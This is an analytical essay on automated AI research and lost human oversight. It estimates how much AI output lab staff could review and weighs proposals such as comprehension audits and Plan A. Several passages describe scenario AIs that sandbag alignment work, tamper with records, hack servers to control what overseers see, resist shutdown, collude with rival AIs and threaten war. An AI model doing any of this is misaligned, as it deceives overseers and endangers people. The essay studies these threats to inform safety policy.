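When something goes wrong today, a lab can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) calls an alignment failure unrecoverable if the system can resist correction and prevent its own replacement, leaving the lab with none of these options.

But an off switch is useful only if people know when to use it. OpenBrain has a working switch for at least two months after the memo, and in the race ending nobody uses it. The warning signs are ambiguous in October, and after that Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees. The real opportunity to use the switch therefore lasts from September, when people first have serious evidence against Agent-4, until November, when Agent-5 begins work. It ends earlier than the story's date of December suggests.

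The opportunity may already have passed by October. *AI 2027* estimates in a footnote that Agent-4 could probably break into some of the servers it runs on and then control what the human teams see on their screens. That fits poorly with the slowdown ending, in which the staff cut Agent-4 off from its shared memory and question it successfully. Agent-4 might be far better at AI research than at predicting what a committee will do, so the staff could surprise it, but they would still be relying on luck. AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing companies departs from the slowdown ending on this point, the shutdown of Agent-4.

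The scenarios are broadly consistent about the importance of being able to remove the system, but they differ on how people lose that ability. In those by Mukobi, Clymer and Ngo, security fails and the AI takes control of computers. In *AI 2027* the failure is mainly political, because people can still shut the AI down but don't want to. Better security might have stopped ALICE but would have done little about Agent-5, which people welcomed into the government.

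Aschenbrenner puts the decisive point earlier, because his plan fails if people can't tell whether the first automated researchers are honest, even if the off switch still works. The lab should therefore establish trust in them before it has to rely on them. His view is probably the more useful one for a company making plans, because a lab can test every week how well it can check its systems, but may not discover that it can't switch one off until it tries.

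### How much could OpenBrain's staff check?

*AI 2027* contains enough figures for a rough estimate of the checking problem. In spring 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and people need "several days" to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. Suppose that this means three days for each copy. Then each day's output requires

200,000 × 3 = 600,000 reviewer-days

OpenBrain's security in early 2026 is typical of a company with about 3,000 people. If it has that many staff, and all of them do nothing but review, they can check

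3,000 / 600,000 = 0.5%

of the work. The other 99.5 per cent goes unchecked, and the next day there is just as much again.

This is only an illustration. "Several" could mean more than three, many of the staff couldn't review AI research, and only the 200 employees in the silo are supposed to know what the strongest models can do. If those 200 did all the checking, they would cover about 0.03 per cent.

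The phrase in *AI 2027* might also refer to all the copies together, in which case the staff could check about a third of the work. That seems much less likely, because the 200,000 copies do as much coding as 1.5 million of the best human coders. To check one day of their work in three days, each of the 3,000 staff would have to review about 170 coder-days of work every day. On the reading used above, each reviewer checks two and a half coder-days of work a day, which is demanding but believable.

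Nobody would try to check everything, of course. A sensible lab would take random samples. With three days for each case, 3,000 reviewers could finish 1,000 cases a day, where a case is one copy's work for one day. If one case in 1,000 contained misbehaviour that a reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding at least one example in a day would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and after a week it would be about 99.9 per cent. Sampling would therefore reveal a common bad habit, such as Agent-3's tendency to cover up failures. It would be nearly useless against a single act of sabotage, which the reviewers would have a 0.5 per cent chance of picking.

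Agent-4's sabotage is closer to the rare kind, because it underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it, and on capabilities research that would lead to its own replacement. The staff could review such research much more heavily than the rest, but they would have to know which projects mattered, and the reviewers would have to recognise good work that Agent-4 had deliberately left undone.

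AI review changes the numbers more, because if Agent-2 read everything and passed on only suspicious cases, people could concentrate on those. But even if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent cases, it would send people about 2,000 of them a day, twice as many as they could examine. OpenBrain would have to make Agent-2 less sensitive, which would let more real problems through. Staff could examine 0.5 per cent of all cases, and their review would be useful only if Agent-2 chose those cases well.

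Lermen makes a similar estimate by counting words. He supposes that 10,000 AI researchers each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute get through about 100 million words a day, so the AIs write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of AIs grows with the world's AI computing power, the ratio reaches about a million by 2030.

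Applying Lermen's method to OpenBrain's 200,000 copies and 3,000 staff implies that people could read less than 0.002 per cent of the output. This is far below 0.5 per cent mainly because he counts everything the AIs write while thinking. The 0.5 per cent figure is more useful for finding bugs, since a reviewer can often check a finished program without reading all the reasoning behind it. But a plot would be most likely to show in that reasoning, so the lower figure may be more useful for finding bad intentions.

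Humans could read summaries, but an AI would have to write them, and it would leave out more than 99.99 per cent of the material. Lermen also expects people to grow complacent and check less carefully once the first few rounds turn up no problems. Researchers have often found the same pattern with other kinds of automation.

### Have real labs started to lose track?

By autumn 2026 some researchers at the leading labs had stopped reading their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several accounts. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and thought human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of the work. A colleague who posts as "roon" wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what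 another had written. People were still reading the code perhaps one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These are individual remarks, and people who feel this way may be more likely to post. Anthropic's figures are more systematic. In August 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that the model does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand the result.

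Bodkin and colleagues also measured code review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. People continued to review about 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI use, but by June 2026 the number of comments they wrote per line had fallen to 46 per cent of its early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes that showed signs of AI use.

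Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across almost three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it points to reviewers having too much work rather than growing lazier. Bodkin and colleagues emphasise this problem, and expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm people long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand. *AI 2027* describes the same sequence. In June the staff have too much to read, and in November they can read the code but can't understand it.

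People can sometimes stop reading code and still control what it does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers long ago stopped writing the low-level instructions that a computer runs. They write in a simpler language, and a program called a compiler translates it. Compilers very rarely make mistakes, and using them has let people build more complicated software that still does roughly what they want. AI coding could turn out the same way. But people trust compilers because compilers follow fixed rules and have been tested for decades. Nobody can yet show that an AI model will carry out an instruction as reliably.

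Chan and colleagues offer a way to tell the two possibilities apart. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. What matters is then

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can change both how much oversight a lab needs and how much it can provide. It frees researchers from routine work, and AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human employees would resent. But it also produces more work to check, raises the stakes of each decision, and deprives people of the detailed knowledge they gained by doing the work themselves. A lab can also have the capacity for oversight and not use it, perhaps to save time or money. OpenBrain's shutdown system is an extreme example.

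They recommend that companies start with three fairly easy measures: how researchers spend their time, what AI agents have permission to do, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. At OpenBrain, the first would have shown people losing track in June, the second would have shown Agent-4 taking over cybersecurity by September, and the third would have shown officials deferring to Agent-5 in 2028. Counting an AI's attempts to subvert its instructions is harder, and working out why reviewers missed past errors is harder still.

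By these measures, real labs have gone some way towards the first two changes but not much further. In early 2026, METR judged that a company making a serious effort could still have shut down any large rogue deployment.

### Stopping when people no longer understand

Because a measurement doesn't determine when a lab should stop, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which work much like a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. Those people have to explain the work without AI help. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably.

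If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team understands it. If the team fails repeatedly, it loses its right to release anything, and the company has to withdraw earlier releases.

A few audits would be enough to find a widespread problem. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

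1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would do better to look for warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on. At OpenBrain in June 2027, perhaps nine projects in ten would fail, and two random audits would be enough.

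This test is useful because it doesn't require proof that an AI is scheming. OpenBrain's safety team loses the argument in the race ending because its evidence is circumstantial. Auditors would have checked only whether the staff understood their own research. In June most of the staff didn't, so the company would have had to stop three months before Agent-4 appeared.

No lab has tried the audit, though, and it could miss the most worrying problem in the scenarios. A team that understood every line of its training code could pass even if the resulting model had goals nobody intended. Competition is a larger difficulty. OpenBrain's leaders ignore many urgent memos because they are afraid of losing to China, and they would have the same reason to weaken or abandon the audits. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and think the strongest remedy would be an outside requirement on all the competing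 labs.

A hard limit on how much AI may speed up research would directly slow the pace. Such a limit would be easiest to impose if one authority ran the research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US project under direct government control and sets out seven safety features for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI never sped up progress more than tenfold, that step would take almost two years instead of about four months.

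But limiting the multiplier to 10 wouldn't ensure that people still understand the research. In January 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 3, every researcher still manages an AI team and chooses what it studies. By June, when the multiplier reaches 10, most of the staff can no longer follow the work. If the story is any guide, a limit meant to preserve human understanding would have to be closer to 3 than to 10, and Anthropic may already have been near that level in October 2026.

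Enforcing it would also be difficult, because nobody can measure the multiplier precisely. Even with METR's access to Anthropic, different analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that wanted to continue could choose the analysis that suited it. Bodkin and colleagues mention other proposals that would be easier to verify, including a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research and a mandatory delay before a lab uses a new model for its own research. The delay would be especially useful against the kind of failure in *AI 2027*, because people would have time to study Agent-4 before it began designing Agent-5.

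Some of the people who would have to obey such rules have asked for help in making them possible. Clark reports that senior figures from the leading Western labs, including the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of OpenAI and Google, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories didn't commit their companies to using these tools to slow down.

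## What separates the endings in which humans keep control from the others?

People lose track of the research in both endings of *AI 2027*. The endings differ mainly in what kind of AI people are relying on when they lose track for good. In the race ending, they never catch up. In the slowdown ending, they can follow the research again for a few months, then fall behind permanently in April 2028, when almost a million AIs are doing research around the clock at 40 times human speed. By then, OpenBrain has an AI with roughly the goals its developers intended.

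### The slowdown ending

The Oversight Committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and a wider range of opinions. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after the enlarged team has proved that it is scheming, and then moves its work to older models such as Agent-3.

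The team then goes back to readable reasoning with a new model, Safer-1, which starts from the same basic training as Agent-2 and thinks in English instead of vectors. OpenBrain doesn't train these thoughts to look nice. Other programs reword them in case the model hides messages in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as Agent-4's. But people can read its plans, so it is unlikely to get away with a plot. They can also see how it is misaligned, so they can tell whether a change in training has worked. They try many training methods, each time reading the resulting model's thoughts and comparing them with the Spec. These methods might include having AIs debate each other, hiding from the model that it is in training, and using perhaps 40 per cent of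 the computing budget for alignment training instead of 1 per cent. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

Safer-3 has a more advanced design, and people can't read its thoughts, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. Older models also check newer ones in the race ending, but the arrangement fails there. It works in this ending because people have read the thoughts of the first model in the series.

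With this method, developers who keep changing the training until a model's thoughts look right may end up with a model whose bad intentions don't show. Changing the training this way is a milder form of training against monitoring tools, which Aschenbrenner advised labs to avoid. By April 2028 in the scenario, AIs have written most of the safety tests, and the researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late.

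### What the slowdown costs

A month of work with Safer-1 brings 20 months of normal algorithmic progress, whereas a month with Agent-4 would have brought 70. DeepCent is two months behind in October and catches up by December.

The president responds with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He effectively closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and has them sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's share and slowly restores its lead. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, while American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 per cent.

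China never joins the slowdown. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't risk falling further behind, so it chooses a quick fix that fails. Its next model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. As in the race ending, the two AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement, but here Safer-4 is on people's side. Around 2030 China's AI systems help to overthrow its government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

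This outcome needs a good deal of luck, as Lifland agreed when asked on AXRP. He said all the authors would at least accept that the people in this ending can't be very confident things will go well. Five things have to happen: the committee votes to slow down, Agent-4 lets itself be shut down, the new training works within a few months, the two countries avoid a war, and nobody on the committee uses the AIs to seize power. If each had an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

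Lifland and his co-authors tried for a while to write an ending that would still go well if alignment took longer than two or three months. He told AXRP that they struggled to write anything that seemed realistic, because the necessary geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make. They also warn in *AI 2027* that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

### A bigger lead

A longer pause requires either a much bigger lead or a rival that also stops. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies on the lead. He wants the United States and its allies to stay far enough ahead of China that they can use some of that lead to work on alignment. Good security is essential, because a country loses its lead if someone steals its model. He would offer China a deal later, once it is clear that America will win. He thinks an early treaty is fanciful, since a country that secretly broke it could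 quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Under this plan, China has to do little until it has lost the race. The American government would have the difficult task of slowing down a project it created to win. The faster research is moving, the more progress a pause gives up. At a multiplier of 10, a three-month pause gives up two and a half years of normal algorithmic progress. China might also act before it has lost. In the slowdown ending, its leaders consider going to war when they see the United States pulling ahead.

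Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough in any case, saying that "most things take more than three months." *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports this remark and his reasons from a podcast interview. Some failures stay hidden until it is too late, so a lab can't simply fix each problem as it appears. A lab may also have to stop and redo its work several times on the way to superintelligence, and safer training may itself take longer.

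### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026 and gives the recommendation that *AI 2027* had left out. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent, since most are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide.
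2. They move the chips to licensed datacentres that both sides can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs, up to a limit that both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in datacentres that are very hard to escape from, and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, if they are very sure that alignment has succeeded, they give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy.

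The inspection equipment would take a year or two to develop. In the scenario in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, both countries halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029.

Companies also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Under this rule, OpenBrain could not have kept its strongest models and their problems within a small silo.

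Plan A still uses an automated lab. Kokotajlo thought even a decade would probably be too short if only people did the alignment research. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could finish it in a few years. The plan therefore has to get useful research out of AIs before anyone knows they are trustworthy. At first it relies on readable reasoning, secure buildings, and monitoring by AIs from other companies and countries. Unlike OpenBrain, a company in Plan A gains little by switching to opaque reasoning, because its competitors face the same rules.

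The table compares what the three approaches require.

| | Slowdown ending | *Situational Awareness* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for alignment | A few months | Whatever part of its lead the United States will spend | About a decade |
| Companies | OpenBrain gives up its best model, and five others close their projects | Join a government-led project with very tight security | Publish their training methods and accept limits on their models |
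| Governments | Overrule the company's leaders and concentrate the country's chips | Fund the project, then slow it down while racing | Inspect each other's datacentres and agree on limits |
| China | Falls behind without starting a war | Stays behind and later accepts American terms | Agrees early and keeps to the deal |

Plan A is the most demanding, and its authors don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if Plan A happens.

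*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of his co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 per cent with a crude limit on computing power for the same period, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The 95 per cent presumably assumes that the deal holds, because the same post gives it about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Even if every failed deal led to disaster, Plan A would still offer half of 95 per cent, or 47.5 per cent, which is more than twice the figure for no slowdown. On these numbers, the argument for Plan A holds despite a high risk of breakdown, but they are one person's guesses.

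The same risk of failure explains why the plan isn't slower. If the risk were constant, a 50 per cent chance of failure in ten years would mean 6.7 per cent a year, and a 25-year pause would have only about an 18 per cent chance of lasting. A secret project could also catch up. The team's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The post's author put the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at around 20 per cent.

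### Would the deal hold?

The most serious technical objection comes from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A slows down work on algorithms but lets countries keep building chips, because more computing power lets them use safer, less efficient kinds of AI. If the deal later broke down, they could use all those chips to race. By Forethought's reckoning, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would then take

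365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033

365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

Plan A would enforce the deal by letting each country destroy the other's new computing power. The United States would build its new datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country broke the deal, both would lose their new datacentres and return to roughly where they started.

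Forethought doubts that the countries would enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China would have to give up its own datacentres, and probably much of its robot industry, to punish it. China would also end up further behind. In 2040, before any enforcement, it would have 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States would have 35 per cent. Afterwards, because of the chips that each side keeps in reserve, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent.

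Forethought suggests that countries start by doing the opposite, which means they stop building chips and improve their algorithms slowly. This would leave less computing power for a later race, and countries could still add chips if necessary. But the AIs might have to use opaque reasoning sooner, and algorithms leak more easily than chips. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

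Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A explains how the two countries could watch and punish each other, but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is too dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. China might also see no need for a deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries.

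A Plan A author replied in the comments that openness and mutual deterrence would be an improvement even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. He added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. This is reasonable, but both countries need to want a deal at the same time. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* similarly distinguishes a shared interest from a bargain that each side has reason to keep.

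Plan A solves a problem that *AI 2027* could not solve, but partly by assuming it away. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario makes America wise by assumption, although it aims to portray other countries realistically. Kokotajlo defended this approach to Axios, saying that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

### Does takeover follow once oversight has lapsed?

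A lapse of oversight doesn't cause a takeover if the AI is aligned. Nobody can check Safer-4, for example, but it is aligned and nothing terrible happens. The scenarios give three reasons why people would find it hard to recover from a lapse if the AI is misaligned.

- **The AI can wait.** It loses little by behaving well until it no longer needs people, so years of good behaviour are weak evidence that it is safe.
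- **People trust it with more.** It gives excellent advice, and officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.
- **It designs its successor.** Replacing the old model with a new one doesn't help if the old model chose the new one's goals.

Together these explain why people in the race ending have little to fight with by 2030. But they depend on the world outside the lab remaining fairly helpless while the AI grows stronger, which several critics dispute.

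Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. In the race ending, medicine cures most diseases before 2030, yet a biological weapon still kills almost everyone. Buterin would expect a society with that much medical technology to also have far better air filters, treatments and ways of detecting infections. He argued that computer security could improve too, and that people could use their own AIs to guard against manipulation.

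*AI 2027* accepts part of this, citing in a footnote theoretical work suggesting that more capable AI will eventually favour defenders in cyberwarfare. Kokotajlo is less hopeful about biology, where he thinks attackers may keep the advantage. Better technology alone can't solve the problem in the story, because by 2030 Consensus-1 runs the economy and the armed forces of both superpowers, so it would probably design and operate the air filters as well. Buterin's defences would help only if they didn't depend on the AI they were meant to stop. That is much of the reason he favours spreading defensive technology widely, which would have to happen before people came to rely on one system for everything.

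Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI system's ability does not by itself give it power. They say that people and institutions decide how much power a system has, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with more important ones. If they are right, a lab could have a superhuman AI researcher that was still far from controlling the army.

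*AI 2027* does assume very fast adoption. In its scenario, robot factories take over existing industry about five times as fast as countries converted their factories for the Second World War, because a million superintelligences are managing the work. In reply to the general objection, Lifland told AXRP that if one country declined to put AIs in charge of its industry, another would do so and overpower it.

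Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the outside world than for the lab. An AI company can hand over its own research without waiting for regulators or customers, and real companies have already partly done so. Slow institutions would therefore do little to stop an AI like Agent-4 from choosing its successor's goals. They could delay what came next, perhaps by many years, but a delay is no obstacle to an AI that can wait, and Agent-5 earns people's trust through a period of reliable work. Extra time protects people only if they use it to discover the AI's goals, or if something else makes waiting dangerous for the AI.

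### Several rival AIs

A competing AI could make waiting dangerous. The AI Futures Project explores this in its later scenario about competing companies, in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, ends up with an aligned model, Elara-3. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is scheming. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

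Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forming an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. It then releases its weights to the public and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, hoping to keep up with the United States. By December 2027 it and its Chinese ally have access to weapons in many countries, but they give themselves only a 10 per cent chance of taking over. They can't wait for better odds because Elara-3 has far more chips and will soon surpass them.

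So they threaten war and negotiate a truce. People keep the Earth, Elara-3 gets a quarter of the resources in space on behalf of the United States and its allies, and the misaligned AIs get the rest of space. To enforce the truce, countries temporarily shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips.

Competition prevents a complete takeover in this scenario, but it also makes the misaligned AI more reckless. Agent-4 helps terrorists and brings the world close to nuclear war. The more patient Agent-5 of the race ending has no need to do either. The result also depends on one of the strongest AIs being aligned. The scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the American government is somewhat more competent, so the better outcome isn't due to competition alone.

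When every powerful AI is misaligned, competition between them may not help people. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but agree to cooperate against humans. AIs with similar training might also share faults. A lab or government that wants AIs to check each other would do better to use models from different developers, as Plan A proposes, and to make sure people can read at least one of them.

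### When a person seizes power

Alignment creates its own danger, because someone has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's leaders fantasise about taking over the world, and an appendix explains how they could do it.

A few executives and security staff could secretly train the company's AIs to be loyal to them. These AIs would build the next generation with the same loyalty, until governments, businesses and armies all relied on them. A chief executive might not need to break any rules. If the Spec told the AIs to obey the head of the company, that person could order them to make their successors secretly obedient, which would probably be legal. The AIs could then give the chief executive's political opponents subtly bad advice, or support a coup with robot soldiers.

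An automated lab makes it easier for its leaders to seize power, much as it helps a scheming AI. It also removes employees as a check on those leaders, as Aschenbrenner feared. Dictators have usually needed soldiers, police and officials who might turn against them, but a ruler could use loyal AIs instead.

Nobody at OpenBrain tries to use the AIs to seize power. Some have moral objections, and others are afraid that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Because Safer-1 thinks in readable English, a secret loyalty would also be hard to hide from the alignment team. The Oversight Committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the Spec, and lets each member see the records of everyone's conversations with the strongest models.

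These rules protect the committee's 10 to 20 members from one another better than they protect the public from the committee. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't think the arrangement could last, because once people understood how much power the committee had, its members would have to give up that power or use the AIs to end democracy. *AI 2027* treats both outcomes as plausible. The humans who keep control in this ending could therefore be a very small group.

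Plan A tries to prevent this by making training public and letting many companies in many countries catch up, but critics think it creates a different risk. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that nearly all AI would run in datacentres that governments can monitor, so governments could see much of what people do. A commenter on the essay added that any plan that spreads power widely has a similar version that leaves power with whoever carries it out, and that governments would prefer that version. The Plan A author replied that every other proposal has the same problem, most of them more severely, and that the plan would still work with much more private use of AI.

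Openness about training helps guard against takeover by an AI or by the people who control it, since researchers who can find a hidden goal in a model may also be able to find a hidden loyalty. But in *AI 2027*, the people who can check OpenBrain's models work for OpenBrain or the government. If the company's chief executive and the president were plotting together to take power, they could choose who did the checking.

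## How much can a detailed story tell us about the future?

A reader can find every step of an automated-lab scenario plausible and still think the whole story unlikely. Suppose that a takeover needs all five steps of the basic plot, from automated research to systems with power that people can't take back. If each step has a 70 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

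0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent. With ten such steps it would be under 3 per cent. This is easy to forget when reading, because details make a story easier to picture while making it less likely to come true.

The steps are not independent, though. Fast progress makes the work harder to check, and weak checking lets misaligned goals survive. To see how much this could matter, suppose there is an even chance that the world is one where AI research is easy to automate and hard to oversee. In that world each step has a 90 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 50 per cent chance. Every step still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

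½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31

which is nearly twice as high. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the scenario just by counting the steps and multiplying.

But the whole story cannot be more likely than its least likely step. Someone who gives only a 20 per cent chance that dangerous goals would go unnoticed can't give the takeover more than 20 per cent, however closely the other steps are linked. Some of the links may also make the story less likely. For example, very rapid progress could frighten a government into stopping the lab. The 31 per cent is for the bare outline, without the stolen model or the 6–4 vote.

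### Which details matter?

Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. He and his co-authors tried to make *AI 2027* as plausible as they could at the level of detail they had chosen.

Lifland gave the AIs' goals in the story, for example, a 10 or 20 per cent chance, but a takeover doesn't require those particular goals. If they had a 15 per cent chance, and two other kinds of goal were just as likely and just as dangerous, the chance of a dangerous goal would be 45 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and Kokotajlo described himself and his colleagues as "extremely uncertain" about what goals an AI like Agent-3 would have. Low odds on one set of goals are therefore only weak evidence against a takeover. The story's careful explanation of those goals also doesn't make a takeover more likely.

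Lifland also sees the safety techniques that OpenBrain tries as one plausible set, but he isn't at all confident that a real company would use the same ones.

The plot depends on timing, however. *AI 2027* says the rise to superintelligence, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In the slowdown ending, a vote to slow down gives people the few months they need to solve alignment. If the rise took five years, they might have that time without a vote.

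### Do the scenarios confirm one another?

Several writers have described a lab that automates its research and loses track of its systems. These writers have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the idea deserves attention than it would be if they had reached it separately.

Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Ngo all worked at OpenAI. Cotra and Ngo both commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo based his account of Agent-3's training partly on Cotra's earlier report, including one of its diagrams. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, named Clymer's story as a predecessor. CFG, a European think tank, later sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, when it wrote its own set of scenarios.

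The works also share story elements. For example, opaque reasoning appears in *AI 2027*, Clymer's story and the story of Sable, and Aschenbrenner expects it too. This probably reflects a common worry among people who think about AI safety, so it shouldn't count as four separate predictions.

A formula from statistics gives an idea of how much the overlap matters. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, such as the year when AI will automate its own research, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they all make the same error. If they are equally accurate, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

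n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For six writers with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but six scenarios from such a small community may be worth little more than one or two.

Disagreement among people with so much in common is more informative than their agreement. Aschenbrenner accepts most of the argument about speed and oversight but doesn't predict a takeover. Mukobi's AI escapes, but Agent-4 doesn't. Their shared background has therefore produced much more agreement about the speedup than about its consequences.

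### What would being right about speed confirm?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's research was moving at roughly the pace of *AI 2027*, if METR's estimate is correct. This makes the rest of the story more likely, but by a limited amount. Suppose a reader had started with a 50 per cent chance of the speedup, a 40 per cent chance of hidden misalignment if it happened, and a 50 per cent chance of a takeover if both did. The chance of the whole story would have been

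0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Once the speedup is certain, the probability that all three steps happen rises to 20 per cent. That is a large increase, but the reader still has no new evidence about the other two steps.

A successful forecast is also some reason to trust the forecasters on other questions, especially similar ones. AI 2027 says that its predictions for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that the later part of the story is much less grounded. Lifland told AXRP that alignment was probably one of the hardest parts to predict. Someone good at extrapolating chip production may be no better than anyone else at predicting an AI's goals.

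The speedup is also consistent with many outcomes, so it doesn't favour one over the others. The two endings of *AI 2027* follow the same events until October 2027, so a correct prediction about 2026 can't show which ending is more likely. People can't judge the misalignment step without evidence about how models behave when nobody can check them. They also need to know how much power institutions will give AI, and whether they could take it back, to judge the takeover step.

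### What do AI researchers think?

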